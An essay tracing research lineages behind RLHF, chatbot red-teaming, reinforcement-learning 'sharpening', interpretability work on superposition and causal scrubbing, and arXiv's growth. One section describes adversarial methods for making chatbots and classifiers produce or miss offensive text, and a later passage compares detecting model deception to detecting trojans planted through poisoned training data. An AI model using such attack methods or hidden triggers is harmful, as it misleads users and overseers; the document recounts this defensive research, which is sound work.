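A translation system normally learns from sentences paired with human translations. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a system that learns from much less information. It produces one translation and receives a score for it, but is never shown a correct translation or told how another attempt would have scored. In the experiments, a program supplied the scores instead of people, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation that was hidden from the system.

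The system gave each translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{w\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a list of measured features and $w$ a list of weights. With a loss $\Delta(y)$ of one minus BLEU and a step size $\gamma$, the update was

$$w\leftarrow w-\gamma\,\Delta(y)\big(\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_w}[\phi(x,y')]\big)$$

For this kind of model, the bracketed term equals $\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)$, so the rule is REINFORCE with a loss in place of a reward and no baseline.

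People find it hard to give consistent scores, so Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues also tried comparisons in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016). Their program draws one translation from the model and another from the same model with the sign of every weight reversed, which favours translations the original model scores low. If the second translation is better, the model needs correcting. The comparison updates the translation model directly, without a reward model. DPO does this too, but with a different loss and with stored pairs.

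They adapted a French–English system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. Learning from comparisons raised BLEU from 25.9 to 27.5, while tuning on reference translations from the new domain gave 28.4. Learning from single scores reached 26.9 and took 3.8 million rounds of feedback, whereas comparisons took 1.2 million. Both methods needed far more feedback than users of a real system would provide, and the feedback was simulated.

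Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, investigated why models learned faster from comparisons. Standard theory favoured a third method, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled translation, but in practice that division made the updates extremely noisy. Comparisons gave the least noisy updates of the three methods in the translation experiment. The paper also treats a complete translation as a single action, a simplification that Ahmadian and colleagues also made for RLHF in 2024. Julia Kreutzer is an author of both papers.

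Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the approach to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. That July, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) made the simulation more realistic in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. In the first sentence of their abstract, they call translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the phrase that RLHF abbreviates.

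They rounded BLEU scores to imitate star ratings, added random noise to imitate disagreement between raters, and raised the scores to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. They fitted the noise to real judgements of 7,200 sentences. They trained with an actor-critic method, which, like PPO, uses a critic's prediction as the baseline.

With undistorted scores, one pass over the data raised BLEU on unseen sentences by 1.82 points for German–English and 0.86 for Chinese–English. On the training sentences, the gains were 2.82 and 1.08 points, measured with a different version of BLEU, and were still at least one point when ratings were limited to 0 or 1. Noise as large as that in the human data cut the gain by about 30%. Harsh ratings did little damage unless the harshness was extreme. The training-sentence results somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the system had already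 seen over 95% of those sentences during ordinary training.

### Real ratings and a learned reward

One project had collected 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from users of an online shop, but learning from them had failed. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) suspected that the ratings were unreliable, and in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* they tested how to collect better ones.

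Sixteen university students rated 800 German–English translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared them in pairs. Agreement was low for both tasks, at 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for each rater's harshness, which is not possible with comparisons, raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28.

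Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two reward models. One predicted the average rating, and the other fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the comparisons, an approach they credit to Christiano's paper. Because 800 translations is a very small training set, about 80% of the training batches came from another 90,000 translations with simulated scores. They used REINFORCE to train the translation system on the predicted rewards, with five samples per sentence and a running average of past rewards as the baseline.

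BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Learning from the 800 ratings without a reward model gave 27.5. These gains are modest, since reference translations from the new domain could have added up to 7 points. But a reward model trained on clean, simulated scores alone reached only 28.2, so the students' ratings were almost as useful.

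This is already the sequence of steps in RLHF, but without the KL penalty. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely words, to keep the system's translations similar to those the reward model had learned from. A KL penalty has a similar purpose.

RLHF later relied mostly on comparisons, which were the less effective kind of feedback in this experiment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes earlier papers for having "advertised" comparisons for summarization and language modelling without evaluating their reliability. This criticism is too harsh on the summarization paper, by Nisan Stiennon and others, which did report how often its paid raters agreed with the researchers. And 800 student judgements can hardly show which kind of feedback is better for other tasks.

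### Rewards and the KL penalty in dialogue

Dialogue researchers started from a different problem. Chatbots of the time gave dull answers such as "I don't know", because those answers are common in the training data and fit almost any question. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and trained them by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. The reward was a weighted sum of three formulas that the researchers wrote themselves:

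- A reply scored well if it was unlikely to provoke one of eight stock dull responses.
- It scored well if it differed from the same speaker's previous turn.
- It scored well if it fitted the conversation, as judged by the probabilities of two fixed models.

Simulated conversations averaged 2.68 turns with ordinary training and 4.48 with the new system. This measure is close to the reward, because a conversation counted as finished when a speaker gave a dull reply from a list of eight phrases or repeated itself. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges who saw five-turn conversations preferred the new system to a strong earlier one 72% of the time and the earlier one 12% of the time. For single replies the result was nearly even, at 40% to 36%. Li and colleagues admit that hand-written rewards cannot cover everything that makes a good conversation, and write that ideally the system would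 "receive real rewards from humans".

The KL penalty of RLHF appears in a paper on melodies and molecules. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note of a tune, froze a copy of it, and used reinforcement learning to teach another copy the rules of music theory. The rules alone were an unreliable guide to good music, so the new policy $q$ also had to stay close to the frozen model $p$. For a sequence $\tau$, the objective was

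$$L(q)=\frac1c\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[r(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the RLHF objective with $\beta=c$. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. In the second application, designing drug-like molecules, more of the outputs were chemically valid.

Sequence Tutor revived KL control and credited its sources. Jaques and colleagues cite Todorov, Kappen and others, and explain what they changed. One earlier method had penalized distance from the policy's own previous version, and another had penalized distance from a uniform distribution. Sequence Tutor introduced a penalty on distance from a fixed, pretrained network, which RLHF also uses. However, it trains with Q-learning, while RLHF uses a policy gradient.

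Including the penalty in the reward adds $\log p-\log q$ at each step. The $\log p$ term favours likely tokens, and the $-\log q$ term keeps the output varied. Li's dialogue reward lacked the second term but already contained something like the first, since part of its third formula was the average log-probability of a reply under a fixed pretrained model.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Over several months, people chatted online with more than 40 chatbots. The researchers later derived rewards from the logs, including the sentiment of the person's replies, the length of the conversation and the number of words typed. They also trained on manual votes from users, but report that manual labelling does not scale.

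A chatbot then learned from the stored conversations alone, so that the researchers could test it before it spoke to anyone. Q-learning from stored data tends to overrate words that the data rarely cover, and this chatbot chose from 20,000 words at every step. The KL penalty counteracts this error by pulling the policy back to plausible language. In live conversations with people, the resulting systems did significantly better than those trained with earlier methods for learning from stored data.

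By 2019, every main part of RLHF had appeared in research on generating text or other sequences, though never all together until Ziegler's group combined them.

| Work | Source of the reward | Reward model fitted to human judgements | Penalty for leaving the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues (2016) | Simulated scores and comparisons | No | No |
| Li and colleagues (2016) | Hand-written formulas | No | In part |
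| Jaques and colleagues (2016) | Rules of music and chemistry | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2017) | Simulated noisy ratings | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | Human ratings and comparisons | Yes | No |
| Jaques and colleagues (2019) | Reactions and votes in live chats | No | Yes |
| Ziegler and others (2019) | Human comparisons | Yes | Yes |

### Breaking chatbots in order to repair them

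Dialogue researchers also paid people to attack their systems, a practice that AI companies now call red-teaming. In 2019 Emily Dinan and others at Facebook asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for harmless ones. They used ordinary supervised learning to retrain the classifier on the messages that fooled it, and repeated the process for three rounds. Workers soon moved from swear words to insults that depend on figurative language or general knowledge, and the retrained classifiers detected these better than the original did.

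In 2020, Jing Xu and others, also at Facebook, had crowdworkers hold more than 5,000 conversations in which they tried to make the chatbot itself say something offensive. The team used the labelled conversations to train a classifier that screens messages during a chat.

Two well-known papers from 2022 cite this work. Ethan Perez and others at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They present this as a way to avoid the cost of handwritten attacks, citing Dinan and Xu. Deep Ganguli and others at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks by people and discuss Xu's conversations as an earlier dataset of the same kind. The word "red-teaming" was new to most chatbot researchers, but both papers revived earlier work, credited it, and greatly extended its scale and automation.

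### Who credits the earlier work

The papers that established RLHF for language models cite their predecessors. Ziegler cites Nguyen's work with simulated ratings, Kreutzer's work on translation and both Jaques papers. The 2020 summarization paper and the InstructGPT paper each cite Kreutzer for translation and Jaques for dialogue. The InstructGPT paper also cites Dinan and Xu, and suggests using Dinan's adversarial procedure to improve its training data. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), which the DPO paper cites for the exponential tilt, also cites both Jaques papers.

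Some later histories omit the earlier work on translation and dialogue. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the measurement of preferences back to a logic book of 1662, but its summary of RLHF research begins with Christiano's paper and a 2017 survey. It then describes Ziegler's paper as the initial work on large language models. This is literally correct, since the translation and dialogue systems were small and specialized, but a newcomer would conclude that nobody had trained a text generator on human judgements before 2019.

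*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) states that researchers studied RLHF in interactive translation before large language models existed, and finds "no marked algorithmic difference" between that work and RLHF for language models. Both use the same basic loop of sampling an output, scoring it and updating the policy. But the comparison overlooks the KL penalty, which Cai's own statement of the RLHF objective includes and the translation papers lacked. This is only one paper, and finding out whether most papers from 2025 and 2026 mention the translation work would require a sample of their introductions.

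Starting with Christiano's paper is also defensible for some purposes. Kreutzer's team took the Bradley–Terry reward model from it. Training machines on human feedback is older than either line of work, and Kreutzer's team cites a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that learned a reward function from a human trainer.

### Does the reward matter? A dispute in translation

In a 2020 paper, Leshem Choshen and others trained translation systems with REINFORCE but gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality. BLEU improved about as much as it did with a meaningful reward, which cast doubt on the whole approach. They concluded that training mostly made the model's probabilities more "peaked". Words the model already favoured gained probability whatever the reward, and a good word that the model ranked low had little chance of rising.

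A constant reward can still change the program. By the identity behind baselines, a constant multiplied by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so the expected update is zero, but individual updates are not. Each one raises the probability of whatever the program happened to sample, which makes it likelier to come up again. Over many updates the probabilities drift, and once a word has become rare the program seldom samples it, so the drift is hard to reverse. Subtracting the average reward would stop the drift completely, because a constant reward of 1 minus its average of 1 is zero. For the same reason, RLOO makes no update when the reward is constant.

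Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test with baselines and two starting points. Both systems translated recorded talks from German into English, but one had already trained on such talks and the other only on a general collection of texts. The reward was again BLEU against hidden references. One of the methods, minimum risk training, samples five translations of each sentence and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which has an effect similar to a baseline.

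| Training | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in probability of the ten likeliest words, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 20.4 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 | 48.5% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.2 | 22.6 | 44.1% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and average baseline | 34.4 | 24.5 | 44.9% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.7 | 27.1 | 44.6% |

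In the new domain, every method made the probabilities about equally peaked, but the improvement ranged from zero to 6.7 points, so peakedness cannot explain the gains. Lower-ranked words could also move up. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the program try less likely words, moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

The constant-reward results weaken the comparison slightly, because all three runs matched the starting model's BLEU score to two decimal places. Perhaps the program kept the starting model because no later version scored higher. If so, the peakedness and BLEU score in that row come from different versions of the model. This does not affect the contrast among the other rows.

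The two papers disagree less about familiar material. There Kiegeland and Kreutzer found gains of only about half a point with any reward. They suggest that this explains Choshen's result, since a model with little left to learn from a reward will do about as well without one. However, they did not reproduce the improvement from a constant reward in either domain. They also used simulated rewards and only one language pair, so their experiment shows that a translation system can learn something new from a reward, but not how much it would learn from real human feedback.

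### The same dispute about reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have asked a similar question about models that learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning, usually with GRPO or a related method. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call "sharpening", in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find instead of uncovering ones it rarely produces.

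The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, but its average pass@100 is 93%, because in 100 attempts it nearly always solves the first problem and usually solves the second at least once. If training raises the first probability to 99% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to about 50% while pass@100 falls to 50%, because the model solves the first problem more reliably but never solves the second.

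In 2025, Yang Yue and others reported that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. They concluded that the training made existing abilities easier to reach and did not add new ones. Matrenok and colleagues accept this conclusion and write that sharpening dominates this kind of training.

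Another result from 2025 closely resembles Choshen's. Rulin Shao and others trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families gained little or nothing. Shao's group traced the effect to the clipping in GRPO, which favours responses that are already likely, and to a habit, peculiar to Qwen, of reasoning in computer code. Random rewards made the model reason this way more often, which happened to improve its score.

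Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than was usual. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The largest gains came where the base model had been weakest, much as Kiegeland and Kreutzer saw their largest gains in an unfamiliar domain. Xumeng Wen and others questioned the test, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. However, Yue's group had checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found valid ones among them, so lucky guesses cannot explain all of the base models' successes.

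With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the base model that multiplies the odds of success on every question by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a success rate of 2% becomes about 5%. A policy that reached this optimum would have a higher pass@k than the base model for every $k$, on every question the base model gets right only some of the time. If pass@k falls, training has not reached the optimum. It may never have sampled a correct answer to a hard question, or it may have improved performance on easy questions at the expense of hard ones.

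Matrenok and colleagues respond by maximizing pass@k instead of the success rate $p$. A small improvement in $p$ then raises the objective $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much as before. With $k=4$, this factor is 2.9 for a question the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time, so training focuses almost entirely on hard questions. They prove that ordinary training reaches the same optimum if the KL penalty is adjusted separately for each question. In their experiments on mathematics and code, this adjustment gave direct control over sharpening without sampling several answers to every question. They also caution that a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has found strategies outside its original range.

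Neither their introduction nor their discussion of related research mentions Choshen, Kiegeland or any other paper on translation. They cite work from 2025 for the evidence of sharpening. They present a new method and don't claim to have discovered the effect, and the translation papers measured word probabilities and BLEU rather than pass@k, so this is not uncited reuse. But a reader who followed only those citations would miss an earlier debate, including the experiment in which using a baseline and an unfamiliar domain changed the conclusion.

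## Two research communities and two vocabularies in interpretability

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, two communities have examined the same language models, often with the same methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how this happened. The older community grew out of research on language processing. The newer one calls its work mechanistic interpretability and has close ties to AI safety.

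### From images to language

Language-processing researchers began publishing studies of the linguistic structure inside neural networks around 2016. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 the ACL, the field's main association, added an interpretability track to its conference. They looked for grammar in attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier word, and linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax. They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations.

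Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. At the time, most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a decision. Olah wanted a name to distinguish his group's approach, which was to study circuits, sets of connected neurons that together carry out part of a computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 some of the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other researchers had been doing similar work for years.

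The communities also published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers did not know the new community existed. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often learned from guides whose reading lists on language models started with work from 2021 or 2022.

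Earlier work on probing is an example of what the newcomers missed. By 2019, researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a successful probe proved little about the model. They introduced better baselines and simpler probes, and some intervened on the model to check whether it used the information. Mechanistic researchers later took up linear probes and met the same objection, that a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

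Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to find which parts of the model change the output. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from the same year on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper he credited as not mechanistic.

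Some of the later work was new. Earlier researchers had described the behaviour of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads combine to continue a repeated pattern, and it interested the older community too.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and part of their evidence comes from its members' complaints on social media. One member, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The posts show the members' irritation more clearly than they show that research was repeated. The publication dates of the probing papers are better evidence of repetition.

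### Why the older community accepted the label

By 2024, people used "mechanistic" in four ways. In its narrow technical sense, the word covers only research that finds the causal mechanisms leading from a model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. More broadly, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also mean any work by the newer community, or all interpretability research.

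The last meaning became possible because language-processing researchers adopted the word themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe give mostly practical reasons for this. The newer community accounted for much of the field's growth, students wanted to join it, and charities linked to effective altruism had given millions in grants. Using the label also signalled that a researcher was taking part in the discussion.

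The label was also accurate for some researchers. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) had become *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* by the time Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) published it in a journal. In a footnote, they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe and endorse the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". By that standard, Geiger's work was more mechanistic than much of the research that had used the name first.

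### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that the AI safety community had been renaming and repeating older research. His strongest example was the community's work on polysemanticity and superposition. He considered it less novel than it seemed because other researchers had studied "entanglement" since about 2012. Judging his claim requires defining the three terms.

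Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote in *Representation Learning* that a representation can entangle and hide the separate causes that shape the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces as an example. A person's identity and expression both affect the pixels, so comparing pixels may not distinguish a change of person from a change of expression. A disentangled representation would represent identity and expression separately.

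A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is a possible explanation for such neurons, namely that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give each feature $i$ a direction $W_i$. If the feature is present with strength $x_i$, the activations are

$$h=\sum_i x_i W_i$$

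Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled and the neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron.

Now let the same two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

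$$W_1=(1,0),\qquad W_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad W_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

No rotation can give three features a neuron each, but the network can still recover the features if they rarely occur together. To recover feature $i$, it computes $W_i\cdot h$ and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the network correctly outputs $1$, $0$ and $0$. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so each appears at half its true strength. If all three are present with strength 1, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero.

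Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features as long as features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

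Polysemanticity is thus close to entanglement, but superposition is a narrower problem. Disentanglement researchers often assume that a few important factors explain the data, and try to give each factor its own dimension. Superposition arises when there are too many rare features to do this. Elhage and colleagues draw this contrast, and suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. Casper also described the 2012 research as concerning entanglement among neurons, which overstates the match, because in the faces example the factors are entangled in the raw pixels.

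His other precedent is closer to superposition. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word by a single vector. They argued that the senses of an ambiguous word lie in "linear superposition" within its vector. For "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act,

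$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

In their model, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. To test the formula, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new vectors for them. With a standard type of embedding, the average cosine similarity between the new vectors and the predicted ones was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, where 1 means the same direction.

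They recovered the senses with sparse coding, a technique already used in neuroscience and image processing. It looks for a set of directions $A_j$, about 2,000 in this case, such that a few of them add up to any given word vector:

$$\min_{A,\alpha}\ \sum_w\Big\|v_w-\sum_j\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Big\|^2,\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ nonzero for each word}$$

Word embeddings usually have a few hundred dimensions, so these directions outnumber the dimensions, just as in Elhage's definition. The sparse autoencoder, which became a popular tool for finding features in language models after 2022, does nearly the same thing. It trains an encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ and a decoder $f_{\text{dec}}$ to minimize

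$$\sum_h\Big(\big\|h-f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(h))\big\|+\lambda\,\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(h)\big\|_1\Big)$$

The encoder's output corresponds to the weights $\alpha$, and the decoder holds the directions. The last term penalizes large weights, which drives most of them to zero. Arora and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on how many weights could be nonzero.

The 2016 and 2022 papers still differ in two ways. Arora and colleagues use "superposition" to mean a sum of vectors, which need not involve a shortage of dimensions. Their word vectors are also fixed, so the vector for "tie" contains every sense of the word regardless of the sentence, while a network's activations change with its input and the network has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can compute with features in superposition by training networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values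 of 100 features.

Elhage and colleagues present this demonstration as their contribution and say that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They discuss disentanglement, neuroscience and compressed sensing, which recovers a mostly-zero list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. Casper conceded that they covered related work much more thoroughly than Olah's earlier articles had. He had criticized a 2020 article for mentioning the disentanglement literature without citing any of it. He was also unhappy with another 2022 paper by Elhage and others, on an activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete. An image classifier from 2012 had already used a form of this competition.

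Anthropic's account of where superposition came from later moved closer to Casper's. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues traced the idea to the puzzle of polysemantic neurons and, separately, to a paper on storing several models in one set of weights. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026 preprint, first released by Anthropic in 2024) traces the modern idea to early work by Arora's group and Gabriel Goh. It adds that superposition arguably amounts to taking compressed sensing and a related branch of mathematics seriously for neural networks.

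### Replies to Casper

As further examples, Casper argued that working out a network's mechanisms is much like program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), and that detecting deception in a model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted by tampering with the training data.

Several readers agreed with Casper's general complaint, and one had noticed similar neglect of outside work in research on learning human values. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the program synthesis example. This objection is right, because Casper had identified a similar problem, not a previously published method. Someone else replied that deception is harder to define than a trojan. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when a certain cue appears, whereas deception depends on the model's reasoning and may not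 change its behaviour so visibly. One reader rejected the criticism more broadly, saying that reframing and reinventing are valuable in themselves, and Casper asked for the reader's argument.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

One reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was another case of duplicated effort because it looked very similar to work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts.

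Both methods test whether a simple algorithm explains what a network does. In an example adapted from Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing*, a network receives a list of numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results.

Geiger's group, whose papers on the subject include *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), tests such explanations with interchange interventions. A researcher runs the network on the numbers 8 and 0, records the activation of part A, and inserts it into a run on 1 and 2. If the explanation is right, the answer changes from no to yes, because part A now indicates a first number above 3. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a score called interchange intervention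 accuracy, which measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the same swap.

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should change nothing if the explanation is correct. It can insert part A's activation for 8 and 0 into a run on 5 and 6, because the first number is above 3 in both. If a part is irrelevant under the explanation, its activations are replaced with those from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. On a small network that checks whether brackets balance, a detailed explanation preserved 72% of the performance. On another network, which continues repeated patterns, a simple explanation preserved 35% and a refined one 86%.

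Redwood Research calls these swaps "resampling ablations". Geiger and colleagues identify them as interchange interventions in which the two inputs agree on the relevant variable, so the basic operation is the same. The complete tests differ in two ways:

- Causal scrubbing automatically accepts an explanation according to which every part of the network carries all the information in the input, because that explanation permits no swaps. Interchange interventions can refute it.
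- If a part affects the output by two routes, causal scrubbing can insert a different activation on each. It therefore tests mixtures of inputs that ordinary interchange interventions cannot produce.

Geiger and colleagues express causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction, but this does not make the two methods equivalent, because the high-level model they use leaves out the algorithm under test. The model's only variables are the input, the output and whether anyone has intervened.

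Redwood's post discusses several related methods but not Geiger's. One of its authors replied to the reader that the team had known Geiger's work well, considered it importantly different and forgotten to cite it. The swap itself is therefore uncited reuse, while the recursive procedure that applies it to a whole explanation is an extension. The reply also rules out the explanation Casper's argument would suggest, that the team had not read outside its own community.

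### Shared workshops, surveys and citations

The communities have moved closer since then. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel discussion in 2023. In 2024, Geiger and Lawrence Chan, a developer of causal scrubbing, both helped organize a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML.

Surveys have become joint work too. Casper, Geiger, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic coauthored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and others (2025). The paper cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the confused meaning of "mechanistic". On polysemantic neurons, it cites papers from 2015 and 2016 alongside Olah's 2017 article, and traces the underlying theory to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) starts its history of causal interpretability in 1986, long before either community existed.

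Some recent papers also combine the vocabularies, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does in its title. It finds that toy models trained from different random starting points can arrange the same features differently across their neurons, and it uses sparse autoencoders to recover the features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, connects superposition with work on sparse coding and compressed sensing from 1996 and 2003. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are present at once, compressed sensing can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. The survey reports that a network needs many more dimensions, nearly $k^2$, if it has to recover the features with a single linear map.

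These are individual papers, and their reference lists may be better than average. Publication habits have been slower to change. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences, but not to the language-processing venues that specialize in the same questions. ICML hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop again in 2026, and its posters included work on linear probes.

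## arXiv, publication speed and the age of citations

Most of the papers compared so far first appeared as preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Authors usually post them on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. CERN Courier (2026) calls it the main channel for circulating papers before review in physics, mathematics and computer science. New papers appear there quickly and in very large numbers, and the speed and volume both affect what an author is likely to have read.

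### From upload to inbox

Before each submission goes online, arXiv's volunteer moderators check that it is genuine research, meets basic scholarly standards and belongs in its subject category. They do not referee it or advise the authors, so a preprint can easily go online without anyone noticing that it omits the closest earlier method.

arXiv can publish a paper less than a day after accepting it. Papers accepted before 14:00 on December 28 will be published at 20:00 that day, according to *Attention Authors* (Boboris, 2026), a notice about holiday closures. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) estimates that language-processing journals usually take six to 18 months from submission to publication.

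arXiv also emails subscribers the new papers in the categories they follow. New work therefore reaches readers without any effort on their part, but they have to go looking for a paper from 2016, and they need to know what its authors called the method.

arXiv receives more computer science papers than anyone can read. Its *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 for the year, an average of 375 a day. From January to July there were 77,181, almost 18 times the 4,360 that *Article statistics for 2011* lists for the same months of 2011.

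### Two papers a month

Growth in arXiv submissions has recently accelerated. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in those last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

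On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, including any that moderators reject. Boboris describes the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Before AI tools, people faced a practical limit on how fast they could produce papers, and moderators dealt individually with those who far exceeded it. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

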